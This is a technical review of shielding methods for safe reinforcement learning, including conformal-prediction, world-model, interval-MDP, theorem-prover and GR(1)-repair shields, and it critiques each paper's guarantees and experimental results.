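A moving robot's errors are not exchangeable, meaning that not every ordering of them is equally likely, because successive errors resemble each other and the controller keeps steering the robot into new situations. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this and use adaptive conformal prediction, a variant by Gibbs and Candès that adjusts the margin according to how often recent errors have exceeded it. This controls the share of misses over a long run, but it does not ensure the 98% chance of success at each step that the safety theorem by Kwon and colleagues assumes.

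The parameters change with each episode, so the program collects new prediction errors during the first 100 steps and doesn't apply the margin until it has finished. For the first tenth of a 1,000-step episode, the robot therefore has no allowance for prediction errors, even though it has only just begun to learn how the floor behaves.

Kwon and colleagues did not test a change in the middle of an episode, but the cart example shows what could go wrong. Suppose the floor freezes, and the program fits its weights to the last 100 transitions, ten of them on ice. If the cart's speeds and pushes were similar before and after the freeze, the weights will be about 0.91 and 0.46. The program then predicts that braking at speed 3 will slow the cart to 1.8, but on ice the cart slows only to 2.8.

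The margin is out of date as well. With 99 small errors from the dry floor and a miss rate of 5%, the ordinary rule keeps the margin small until the program has recorded five large errors. With 999 small errors, that number rises to 52. The adaptive version adjusts sooner, but only after a miss, which may already be a collision.

### A bound on the average

The theorem by Kwon and colleagues bounds the average cost rate, the long-run share of steps on which the robot violates the safety requirement:

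average cost rate ≤ δ + ε̄(1 − δ)

Here ε̄ is the long-run share of steps on which no action passes the shield's test. Kwon and colleagues set δ to 2%. If some action always passes, ε̄ is zero and the bound is 2%, which still permits 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. If no action passes on 5% of steps, the bound rises to 6.9%.

The theorem therefore allows some violations, and because it bounds a long-run average, it does not limit the number in any one episode. The version in the main text is trivially true because it requires only that some ε̄ between 0 and 1 satisfy the inequality, and ε̄ = 1 gives a bound of 100%. The proof in the appendix gives ε̄ its meaning, but a designer cannot know its value in advance.

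### Tests on simulated robots

The experiments used Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. A simple "point" robot and a car each had to reach a goal, press a button, push an object and drive in a circle while avoiding hazards or staying inside a boundary. For each episode, the experiments scaled gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by random factors between 0.3 and 1.7.

The six baselines, Saute, PPO-Lag, RCPO, CPO, CUP and USL, are learning algorithms that limit or penalise safety costs. All of them received the true parameters. Kwon and colleagues built their own method on RCPO but did not give it those parameters. They added the shield and a training term that discourages actions with high expected future costs.

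The table gives the percentage of unsafe steps near the end of training. The last four columns are for the full method with different numbers of candidate actions:

| Robot and task | RCPO | 5 candidates | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 2.50 | 2.27 | 2.29 | 1.96 | 2.34 |
| Point, button | 1.69 | 2.43 | 1.98 | 2.19 | 1.58 |
| Point, push | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
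| Point, circle | 2.47 | 1.38 | 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.87 |
| Car, goal | 2.23 | 2.12 | 1.84 | 2.51 | 2.65 |
| Car, button | 1.89 | 1.86 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 1.52 |
| Car, push | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Car, circle | 1.58 | 1.28 | 1.44 | 1.88 | 1.49 |

The paper's methods beat RCPO in only 19 of these 32 comparisons, although the paper says they "consistently achieve lower cost rates". With 50 candidates they did so in seven of the eight tasks, and with 20 they did so in two. Each value is an average over three training runs, and the runs often differed from each other by more than the methods did. Matching RCPO is still an achievement, because RCPO is given the friction and the paper's methods have to infer it.

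Much of the improvement may come from the training term. When Kwon and colleagues used PPO-Lag as the base algorithm, the point robot was unsafe on 13.4% of its steps in the circle task. The training term alone reduced this rate to 2.2%. With the shield added, the rate was between 2.0% and 4.3%, depending on the number of candidates. The shield seemed to help the car in the same task. Its rate was 2.6% with plain PPO-Lag, 1.7% with the training term, and between 0.9% and 1.5% with both.

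To test unseen parameters, Kwon and colleagues drew the factors from the ranges 0.15 to 0.3 and 1.7 to 2.5, and added two hazards in every task except the circle. In their plots, the full method combines high returns with low cost rates. CPO and Saute also kept costs low but earned less reward. In a further test on a two-legged running robot with 14 hidden parameters and a speed limit, the method again balanced reward and safety better than RCPO.

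The shield increased each episode's running time by 5% to 45% over RCPO alone, adding at most about 1.8 seconds. The full check ran on only 7% to 29% of steps because the robot was usually far from any hazard.

### Imagining the next 30 steps

One or two steps is a short forecast. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier looked 30 steps ahead with a recurrent world model, a network that learns to simulate the environment. They used DreamerV3, whose memory follows the update

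hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Here h is the hidden state, a is the action, and z is a compact description of the current screen image. During play, the network computes z from the image and h. To simulate a future, it predicts z from h alone, so it can continue for many steps without new images.

The agent's policy takes h and z as inputs, so its actions depend on the whole history. Few other shielding experiments use a controller with recurrent memory.

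Before each action, the program simulates 512 futures in a learned world model, each 15 steps long, that begin with that action and continue with the agent's own policy. A second network, the safety critic, estimates the safety penalties that would follow, which extends the horizon to 30 steps. If a large enough share of the futures has no violation, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a backup policy takes over, which the program has trained in the same world model to minimise safety penalties.

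Goodall and Belardinelli want a violation probability of at most 0.1 over the horizon and allow for an estimation error of ε = 0.09. At least 1 − 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.99 of the 512 futures, or 507, must therefore be safe.

### How model error enters the bound

Imagined futures can mislead for two reasons. The program draws only a limited number of them, and the model that generates them may be wrong. The theorem handles both. It states that the estimate is within ε of the true probability, with confidence 1 − δ, if the number of futures m satisfies

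m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2/δ)

and the model's predicted distribution over next states differs from the true one by at most ε/n in every state, where n is the number of steps. With a perfect model, a quarter as many futures would do.

For ε = 0.09 and n = 30, the permitted difference is 0.003. A model that assigns a probability of 0.10 to an enemy's hit exceeds this limit if the true probability is 0.11. Even in a grid world with four actions and four possible next states, the paper's formula requires about 11.5 million attempts at each action in each state to get within 0.003 with 95% confidence.

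The number of futures is also too small. With m = 512, the formula gives δ = 0.25, so the theorem provides only 75% confidence in each estimate, and 95% confidence would require 911 futures. The inequality behind the theorem overstates the sampling error when risks are small, so sampling error is probably less of a problem in practice than model error, which nobody measured.

Atari games add a difficulty because the screen does not show the full state. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that if the recurrent memory retains everything relevant in the history, a model predicts the next environment state at least as well as it predicts the next memory state. They note that DreamerV3's training minimises the error in predicting the next memory state "in the hope that" their other theorems then apply. Training does not establish that the memory is complete or that the error is small enough. Hamel-De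 le Court and colleagues argue more generally that shields based on learned dynamics usually lack guarantees for a finite number of samples, citing sampling and learned latent representations as reasons.

### Fewer violations in Atari games

The experiments covered five games, with one training run of ten million steps per method. The rules forbade, for example, crashing the car in Enduro and running out of oxygen in Seaquest. The agent received labels that indicated whether each state was safe. The table gives the total number of violations during training:

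| Game | DreamerV3 alone | With the shield | With a learned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 16,802 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 359,018 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 174,217 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 567,559 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 64,679 |

The shield reduced violations in every game, by 97% in Kung-Fu Master but only 21% in Enduro. Rainbow, an older algorithm with no protection, had only 108,000 violations in Enduro. The shield did not lower scores, and the best score in Seaquest rose from 4,860 to 145,550, probably because the rules against being hit and running out of oxygen also help the agent survive.

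Goodall and Belardinelli's method had tens of thousands of violations, far more than the Seaquest shield of Alshiekh and colleagues, which had a correct abstraction. Their method does without that prior knowledge, and they acknowledge that it has few guarantees early in training, when the world model, the critic and the backup policy are all untrained.

The experiments did not change a game's dynamics during training. If the dynamics changed, the policy, the shield and the backup would all rely on the same outdated model, so the backup might fail in the same situations the shield failed to detect. New experience would correct the model, but only after the agent had acted under the changed dynamics.

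### Two successors from 2026

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) also checks actions in a learned latent space, but for agents that must adapt to new tasks without retraining. These agents keep their weights fixed and choose actions based on their history, including earlier episodes. The shield encodes the same history and uses several critics to predict each action's future cost. It subtracts the highest prediction for an action from the remaining safety budget to get a margin.

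If the budget is 5 and an action's predicted cost is 3, the margin is 2 and the shield does not change the action's probability weight. If the predicted cost is 7, the margin is −2 and the shield multiplies the weight by e⁻², or about 0.14. The agent may still choose that action, so the paper calls the margin a soft risk signal and not a hard certificate.

Its theorem shows that, after one step, the best available margin is at least the chosen action's margin minus the critic's error and minus a constant times the latent prediction error. If these two error terms add up to 0.5 per step, a margin of 1 could be gone after two steps. The shield earned more reward than a strong baseline on four of five benchmarks and had an equal or lower average cost on all five.

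Another remedy is to start with an already verified backup controller. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, assume a simple linear backup controller and an invariant set in which it can keep the system forever. The shield lets the learned policy act if the backup controller could then return the system to that set within N steps without a safety violation.

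To check this, the program uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The uncertainty is large where there are few data. The program can calculate the uncertainty of a whole recovery path directly, without sampling possible futures.

The risks permitted at each step must add up to the total, so a 5% limit over 1,000 steps allows a risk of 0.005% per step. Goodall and Belardinelli report no violations in a set of continuous control tasks. The proof holds for any learned policy, but it requires well-calibrated uncertainty estimates and a valid invariant set. A heavier load could invalidate both, making the backup less reliable when the system most needs it.

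### A finite model built from data

Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, do most of the computation before the system runs. They learn the dynamics from data using deep kernel learning, a Gaussian process whose inputs first pass through a neural network. They then divide the continuous state space into finitely many cells and compute a shield for the resulting finite model.

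The finite model is an interval MDP, which gives a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability. Suppose a robot moves along a line divided into cells one metre wide. From anywhere in one cell, the learned model predicts that an action leads to a position between 3.2 and 3.8 metres. A prediction error of up to 0.1 and noise of up to 0.05 widen this range to between 3.05 and 3.95. This lies within the cell from 3 to 4, so the robot will almost certainly land there.

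If the predicted range were 3.5 to 4.3, the widened range would overlap two cells. The program could then bound the probability of landing in each cell only between 0 and 1. Smaller cells reduce such overlaps, but halving their width in six dimensions multiplies their number by 64.

The shield computation assumes the worst probabilities in the intervals and the most dangerous controller that the shield would still permit. It removes every action that brings the total risk to the limit or above, and repeats until nothing changes. If no action in a state keeps the total risk below the limit, it keeps the safest one and marks the state as uncertified. Risks therefore cannot add up unnoticed, which they could when a shield limited the risk of each action separately.

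Reed and Lahijanian's claim that the result contains the maximal set of safe policies is too strong. In the four-state chain, action B has a risk of 0.1. With a limit of 0.15, their algorithm allows B only in the last state. A controller that takes B only in the first state is equally safe, but the shield blocks it.

The theorem gives a stronger guarantee than the two main predictive shields because it bounds the probability of ever violating the specification. It assumes noise with a known bound, independent samples, and a known limit on how irregular the unknown dynamics can be. As stated, it also covers only controllers that choose the same action throughout a cell, which an RNN may not do. But the calculation already accounts for the worst permitted action in every cell, so the bound should extend to recurrent controllers.

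### From two dimensions to a satellite

Reed and Lahijanian collected 1,000 data points for each mode of operation of a two-dimensional system. Building the finite model took about 16 minutes, and computing the shield took less than a second. They simulated 1,000 steps from each of a million random starting states and found no violations.

The second example is an Earth-observing satellite with 35 actions, such as pointing at the sun, sending data and photographing targets. It must keep its battery above 20% and its reaction wheels, which turn the satellite, below a maximum speed. With only six state variables, the finite model still had 51,450 states and took 17 hours to build from 125,000 data points per mode, while building the shield took under five minutes.

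The specification required safety only for the next two steps (two minutes). The program certified 59.6% of the states, and in 20.4% no action qualified. When Reed and Lahijanian required safety at all times, the algorithm found no safe action in any state.

In simulation, the two-minute shield did much better than its guarantee. Without the shield, all 1,000 satellites taking random actions failed well before completing ten orbits. With it, all 1,000 survived. Ten low orbits take roughly 15 hours, so the theorem does not explain this success. Because the actions were random, the test also does not show how the shield would work with a trained network.

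A change in the dynamics would invalidate the data behind the intervals, and replacing the model would take another 17 hours plus the time to collect new data. The function encoder can update its weights within an episode, but its theorem covers only an average. If friction stays within a known range, a designer could collect data across that range and widen the intervals to cover it. The shield would need no update when the friction changed, but it would be stricter from the start. The satellite's intervals were already too wide to certify any action for all time.

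## Shields for changed requirements and broken assumptions

Reed and Lahijanian computed the satellite's shield for one fixed specification. If the operator raised the minimum battery level, they could reuse the finite model but would have to compute a new shield, which took them up to five minutes. A robot exploring an unfamiliar building cannot wait that long, because every obstacle it discovers adds a place it must not enter. Sometimes the environment breaks an assumption so badly that no shield can enforce all the original rules, and the specification has to change.

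### One shield per obstacle

*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) avoids recomputing the shield from scratch by doing most of the computation before the robot starts. The designer lists n sets of safe states, each with the requirement that the robot never leave it. Any combination of these requirements may apply at a given moment, so there are 2ⁿ possible specifications, which together are called a parametric safety specification.

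Corsi and colleagues simulate a robot that sees a square area around itself. On the coarsest grid, the square has 20 × 20 cells, each with one requirement, "never enter this cell". Preparing a shield for every possible arrangement of obstacles would take 2⁴⁰⁰ (about 10¹²⁰) shields, so they compute only one per cell. When the robot sees which cells are occupied, the program combines the shields for those cells.

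The obvious way to combine two shields is to allow only the actions that both of them allow, but this can leave no action at all. Suppose a vehicle that cannot stop or reverse is driving around a roundabout. One exit leads into a lane, and the lane ends at a T-junction. Shield A keeps the vehicle out of the right branch, and shield B keeps it out of the left branch:

| Place | Shield A allows | Shield B allows | Both allow | After removing dead ends |
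|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | circle, exit | circle, exit | circle, exit | circle |
| Lane | ahead | ahead | ahead | – |
| Junction | left | right | – | – |

Each shield is correct for its own requirement. When both requirements apply, the vehicle has no safe action at the junction, and once it enters the lane it can no longer avoid violating a requirement. Simply intersecting the two shields still lets the vehicle take the exit.

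The program therefore has to remove dead ends. It deletes every state that has no allowed action, then every action that could lead to a deleted state, and repeats this until nothing changes. Deleting the junction removes "ahead" from the lane, and deleting the lane removes "exit" from the roundabout. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu did not do this when they combined their regional shields.

Starting from the intersection loses no safe option if each shield allows every action that is safe for its own requirement. A controller that satisfies both requirements also satisfies each one separately, so both shields allow everything it does. The correct combined shield therefore lies inside the intersection, and the program only has to delete parts of it. This is faster than computing a new shield from scratch because intersecting the shields has already removed many transitions.

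### A robot with limited sight

The robot has a position and a heading, and it sets its forward speed and turning rate every 0.1 seconds. Small disturbances push it off course. As with the satellite, the program divides the continuous states into cells and treats every cell the robot's motion could touch as reachable.

New obstacles could still make the robot's current position unsafe before it can react, as the stronger pump did in the water tank. Corsi and colleagues prevent this by treating everything outside the visible square as an obstacle, so the shield in use already keeps the robot away from any obstacle it later discovers there. In the revised version of the paper, they also keep the old shield in use until they find a new one that covers the robot's current state.

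The first version switched to a new shield at every step, on the reasoning that moving could only reveal that some supposedly unsafe places were safe. But the visible square moves with the robot, so places behind it drop out of view and count as obstacles again. A robot that needed that space to turn around could end up in a state that the new shield doesn't cover. The old shield still covers that state, and its guarantee still holds because the obstacles don't move.

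Computing the individual shields took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on cell size. Corsi and colleagues then tested the method on 70 randomly generated navigation tasks. Combining the shields took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step on average. On the finest grid, this was up to five times faster than computing a new shield at every step. The robot never hit an obstacle, although it sometimes got stuck.

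Corsi and colleagues conclude that the method is practical, but a few seconds per step is far too slow for a robot that needs a new command every 0.1 seconds. The simulation can pause until the program finishes, but a real robot would have to keep following the old shield while it waits. That would be safe, but it would confine the robot to the area it could see when the program computed that shield. The method also doesn't cover moving obstacles, which they leave to future work. If a door closes inside the visible area, the old shield may already have let the robot into the doorway.

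### A train on an unknown slope

Corsi and colleagues take the robot's physics as known. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) allows unknown quantities in the physics. Its shield starts strict enough for every value these quantities might have and becomes more permissive as measurements narrow the range. An expert writes the equations and proves them safe with a theorem prover, whereas Kwon and colleagues left a similar task to neural networks.

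In one of their examples, a train has to stop before a given point on a track whose slope it doesn't know. Let f(x) be the acceleration that the slope adds at position x, which is positive downhill. The expert knows only that f never exceeds F and changes by at most k per metre. If the brakes alone slow the train by B, it can count on slowing by at least B − F. From speed v, its stopping distance is then at most

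d₀ = v² / 2(B − F)

At 20 metres per second, with B = 1 and F = 0.5, this gives 400 metres.

Now suppose measurements show that f is at most y at the train's current position. Over the next 400 metres, it can rise to at most y + 400k. The train therefore brakes harder than the first calculation assumed, and a better bound on its stopping distance is

d = v² / 2(B − min(F, y + k·d₀))

With y = 0 and k = 0.0005, the slope adds at most 0.2 along the way, so the train can stop within 250 metres.

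The shield allows the train to accelerate only if it could still stop in time after accelerating until the next decision. If decisions are one second apart and the engine can add 0.5 metres per second each second, the train needs 462 metres of free track without measurements and 307 metres with them. If less track is free, the shield applies the brakes.

### Paying for knowledge from a safety budget

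The sensor readings are noisy, so they can only give a bound that holds with high probability. A reading ωᵢ at position xᵢ equals f(xᵢ) minus random noise with standard deviation σ. With n equally weighted readings, the train can use the bound

y = average of (ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ|) + zσ/√n

Here z depends on the accepted risk of error and is about 5.6 for a risk of 10⁻⁸. Using more readings reduces the last term, but the extra ones come from further back, where the slope may have been different. If σ is 0.1 and the train takes a reading every 20 metres, the margin above the average reading is 0.56 with one reading, 0.22 with 16 and 0.55 with 100.

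The best number of readings to combine depends on the track and the sensor, so Feng and colleagues let the agent learn it. The agent also learns when to use its safety budget, the total probability of failure that the designer accepts. Each new statistical bound uses part of this budget. When too little is left for the requested bound, the program skips that update and keeps its existing bounds.

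The agent could invalidate these statistics by choosing convenient readings. Suppose each reading has a 1% chance of making the slope look dangerously gentle. If the agent took 100 readings and kept only the most favourable, the chance of an error would be 63%. The program therefore hides the readings while the agent decides how to weight them. It also doesn't use the same reading in two control cycles, because the first use may have influenced what the train did next.

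### What the expert has to provide

The automation begins only after an expert has supplied five things:

- equations for the system, with the unknown quantities and assumptions about them, such as F and k
- the distribution of the sensor noise
- a rule for which actions are allowed, including a fallback such as full braking
- an invariant, a condition that describes the states from which the train can stay safe
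- formulas that turn readings into bounds

The software turns these into statements for the expert to prove. The invariant must imply safety, no allowed action may break it, and at least one action must always be available. Each formula must produce a valid bound. Any state that satisfies the invariant must still satisfy it after a bound is tightened. This last condition makes it safe to update the bounds at any moment, so the train never has to wait for a new shield that covers its current state.

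The case studies required 32 proofs. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion, completed 27 of them automatically or with trivial help. According to Feng and colleagues, an experienced user needs less than an hour for each of the other five. Writing the model and finding the invariant also take skill, and Feng and colleagues do not measure how long these steps take.

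If the assumptions hold and the system starts in a state that satisfies the invariant, then by the theorem the system stays safe forever with probability at least 1 minus the safety budget. Unlike the satellite's two-minute guarantee, this one has no time limit, because the expert works with the equations directly instead of dividing the state space into cells.

### Results on trains, a river and aircraft

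Feng and colleagues tested four tasks, one of them in two versions. In the first, a train carries goods up and down the same hill. In the second, a train runs on a new track in every episode. In the third, a robot with a lamp must find a bridge across a river at night. In the fourth, an aircraft must avoid another that may or may not follow standard collision-avoidance rules.

The fixed shield in the table never updates its bounds, although its agent still receives the improved bounds as an input. The values are averages over three training runs:

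| Task | Return, no shield | Return, fixed shield | Return, adaptive shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train, uneven tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train, even tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Crossing the river | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Avoiding an aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

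Neither shield allowed any crashes. The theorem predicts this for simulators that satisfy its assumptions, so the returns are more informative. In three of the five rows, the adaptive shield recovered roughly 80% to 95% of the reward lost with the fixed shield. The robot at the river couldn't learn the task with the fixed shield, because that shield treats every part of the river as unsafe until the robot has located the bridge. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank.

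The risk budget was 0.001 for all of training in the single-hill task and 10⁻⁷ per episode in the other tasks. The aircraft task had at least 10,000 training episodes, so the bound on the risk of any crash during training was about 0.1% or slightly more. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* reports that the shields took 2% to 14% of training time, with at most about 2.4 milliseconds per step.

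The guarantee assumes that the unknown quantities stay fixed once the program starts estimating them. The slope may vary along the track but not over time. In another version of the train example, the unknown quantity is how strongly the train responds to its controls. If the program measured this on dry rails and rain then made them slippery, the bounds would be wrong, and the program would not loosen them because it only accepts tighter ones. The expert could probably let the response vary with time at a limited rate, just as the slope varies with position. Old readings would then gradually become less useful, but the expert would need to know how fast rain can change the rails.

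### Specifications that state their assumptions

A shield can also treat a broken assumption as a signal to change the specification. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, use a form of LTL that separates what the environment is expected to do from what the system must do. GR(1) is short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1. A GR(1) specification has the form

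(θᵉ ∧ Gρᵉ ∧ GF J₁ᵉ ∧ …) → (θˢ ∧ Gρˢ ∧ GF J₁ˢ ∧ …)

The left side contains the assumptions about the environment, and the right side the system's guarantees. On each side, θ restricts the starting state, and ρ restricts how one step may follow another. The operator F means "eventually", so GF J means that J must become true again and again. This lets GR(1) express liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, as well as safety properties.

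Synthesising a controller from a GR(1) specification takes polynomial time, while full LTL takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case. Restricting specifications to GR(1) therefore makes it more realistic to compute a new shield while the system is running.

If the environment breaks an assumption, the whole formula is true whatever the system does, as in the paradise state of Alshiekh and colleagues. Georgescu and colleagues monitor the assumptions so that the program detects when the guarantee no longer applies.

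### The mine pump

Their main example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. It must not run when there is methane in the air, because a spark could cause an explosion. The specification has two guarantees and two assumptions:

| Type | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee 1 | G(highwater → X pump) | If the water is high, the pump runs at the next step |
| Guarantee 2 | G(methane → X ¬pump) | If there is methane, the pump is off at the next step |
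| Assumption 1 | G((Y pump ∧ pump) → X ¬highwater) | Two steps of pumping bring the water down |
| Assumption 2 | G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane) | High water and methane never occur together |

The operator Y means "at the previous step". As long as assumption 2 holds, at most one of the guarantees applies at a time. If both conditions occur together, guarantee 1 requires the pump to run and guarantee 2 requires it to be off, so no action satisfies both, as at the T-junction. Here, however, the controller could not have avoided the conflict by choosing differently earlier, because the environment controls the methane.

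The program repairs the specification as follows:

1. A monitor detects high water and methane at the same time, and the agent pauses.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened. In this case, it can simply delete assumption 2.
3. A synthesis program checks whether the system can still meet both guarantees. If it can, it computes a new shield and the repair ends.
4. If it cannot, the synthesis program produces a counter-strategy, a way for the environment to force a violation. Here, the environment only has to produce high water and methane together.
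5. The learning program weakens the guarantees until this strategy no longer causes a violation, and the synthesis program computes a shield for the result.

The learning program uses inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules consistent with given examples. The examples here are the observed run and the counter-strategies. The result is a readable formula, so an engineer can see what changed. Guarantee 1 becomes

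G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump)

and guarantee 2 stays as it was. When both conditions occur together, the pump now stays off and the water may rise.

The program could also have weakened guarantee 2, which would have let the pump run in methane. Both repairs meet the paper's formal conditions, which require only that the new specification be achievable, fit the observed run and be no stronger than the old one. Georgescu and colleagues choose the first repair by assuming that running the pump in methane is highly dangerous. This somewhat undercuts their statement that there is "no need for a human to rewrite the specification", since someone still has to tell the program which rule matters more.

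They trained DQN agents in a mine where high water and methane never coincided and tested them in one where they could. The agents also had to keep electricity and switching costs low. In the table, the fixed shield enforces both original guarantees where possible and lets the agent decide when they conflict. The last two rows are controllers that the synthesis program produced without any learning:

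| Controller | Reward in the test | Test episodes that satisfied the repaired rules |
|---|---|---|
| DQN without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| DQN with the fixed shield | −747 | 0% |
| DQN with the adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |
| Synthesised from the original rules | −821 | 0% |
| Synthesised from the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |

With the fixed shield, the agent ran the pump in methane at least once in every test episode. Repairing the specification prevented this but slightly reduced the reward. The 100% figure and the abstract's "perfect logical compliance" refer only to the repaired rules, so they don't count the times when the water was high and the pump stayed off because of methane.

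Some broken assumptions never trigger a repair. Georgescu and colleagues also consider the goal that high water must always eventually go down. The system cannot achieve this if methane is present forever, so they assume that the air is repeatedly clear of methane for two steps in a row. No finite observation can disprove this assumption, because the methane might still clear later. The monitor can only warn an engineer after a long wait, and the mine may have flooded by then.

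### Seaquest with a faster oxygen leak

In the second experiment, a submarine must rescue divers without running out of oxygen. The tank holds 64 units, the greatest depth is 92, and the submarine rises or sinks by 4 per step. The original specification assumes that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step. In the test, consumption doubles once the oxygen level falls to 48.

Under the repaired assumption, the oxygen falls by one or two units per step. According to the paper, the submarine can still avoid running out of oxygen and always reach the divers eventually, so the program changes only the assumption and not these two goals. The submarine can meet both goals only if no diver is close to the bottom, because a return trip to depth 92 takes 46 steps and would use more than a full tank at the new rate.

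Georgescu and colleagues trained PPO agents at the old rate and tested them with the change. The table shows averages over five runs, and the percentages are the shares of episodes in which the submarine never ran out of oxygen:

| Shield | Reward in training | Reward in the test | Oxygen rule kept in training | Oxygen rule kept in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 142 | 0 | 19% | 0% |
| Fixed, considers only oxygen | 377 | 0.2 | 100% | 1% |
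| Fixed, considers oxygen and depth | 224 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Prepared for the faster rate | 262 | 76 | 100% | 100% |
| Adaptive | 225 | 59 | 100% | 100% |

The adaptive shield kept the submarine supplied with oxygen. The shield that allowed for the faster rate from the start did too, and it did not reduce the reward in training. An engineer who can foresee the change may therefore not need a repair. Both agents earned over 70% less reward in the test than in training. Georgescu and colleagues suggest that the task had become harder and that the agents may have memorised routes that no longer worked.

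The timing of the change was also favourable. A submarine that dives straight down from the surface is at depth 64 when its oxygen reaches 48. Its return takes 16 steps and uses 32 units at the new rate, leaving 16 units. Suppose instead that consumption doubles when the submarine is at the bottom with 30 units. The old shield allows this state because the ascent takes only 23 steps. At the new rate, the oxygen runs out after 15 steps, when the submarine is still at depth 32.

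The conditions that Georgescu and colleagues give do not ensure that the repaired winning region contains the current state, although they conclude that it always does and that the agent can therefore continue safely. For example, a specification may be achievable from the surface with a full tank but not from the bottom with 30 units of oxygen. The paper also acknowledges that the repair loop can become a bottleneck for large specifications but gives no repair times, which matter because the agent continues to consume oxygen while paused.

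### When the change falls outside the plan

In the water tank example, the approach of Corsi and colleagues requires the designer to anticipate which limits the operator might set. The designer could prepare shields for maximum levels of 80, 90 and 100 litres and switch between them when the operator changes the limit. If the operator chooses 90 while the tank holds 95, no shield can prevent a violation, because the level is already above the new limit. The shields would not cover a stronger pump, because the method assumes fixed physics.

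Feng and colleagues could treat the pump's flow as an unknown of up to 3 litres per second. Their shield would at first forbid opening the valve when the tank holds more than 90 litres, and would raise this limit to 93 once measurements showed a flow of at most 2 litres per second. This protects the tank whichever pump it has at the start. But if an engineer replaces the weaker pump with the stronger one after the shield has adapted, the tank overflows as it did with the old shield.

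The repair method does not need a list of possible pumps. It starts when the monitor first detects an inflow of 3 litres per second, but by then the valve has been open for a second and the tank holds 96 litres. The printed algorithm checks whether the original rules are achievable under the new assumption. They are achievable for a tank that starts half full, so the algorithm keeps them all. However, the new shield has no safe action in the current state, because the valve must stay open for two more seconds.

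Weakening a goal would be the right response here. The three-second rule only limits wear, so the system should break it and close the valve at once. To find this repair, the program would have to check whether the rules are achievable from the current state and rank an overflow as worse than a worn valve. An engineer can set that ranking in advance, even without knowing which assumption will fail.

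### Controllers with and without memory

None of the three papers reports testing a recurrent controller. Corsi and colleagues say only that their controller was trained by reinforcement learning with knowledge of the whole map. Feng and colleagues used soft actor-critic agents and list no recurrent layers in their setup. Georgescu and colleagues used a feedforward network with two layers of 64 units for the pump and a convolutional network for Seaquest.

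The shields of Corsi et al. and Georgescu et al. should work with an RNN unmodified because the shields treat the controller as a black box. Corsi et al. define the controller as a function of all past states. The pump's shield would still have to read the water and methane levels directly.

Using an RNN requires more care in the method of Feng and colleagues, because their agent also decides how to use the sensor readings. If the network received the raw readings, it could store which ones were favourable and give them more weight, which would invalidate the statistics. Its inputs would have to be limited to those the tested agents received, such as the current bounds, the number of available readings and the remaining budget. These already summarise much of what the agent would otherwise need to store.

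The training procedure in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* would also need to change for an RNN behind a post-shield. When the shield overrides an action, the procedure stores the action that the agent proposed, but the RNN needs a record of the action that the shield executed.
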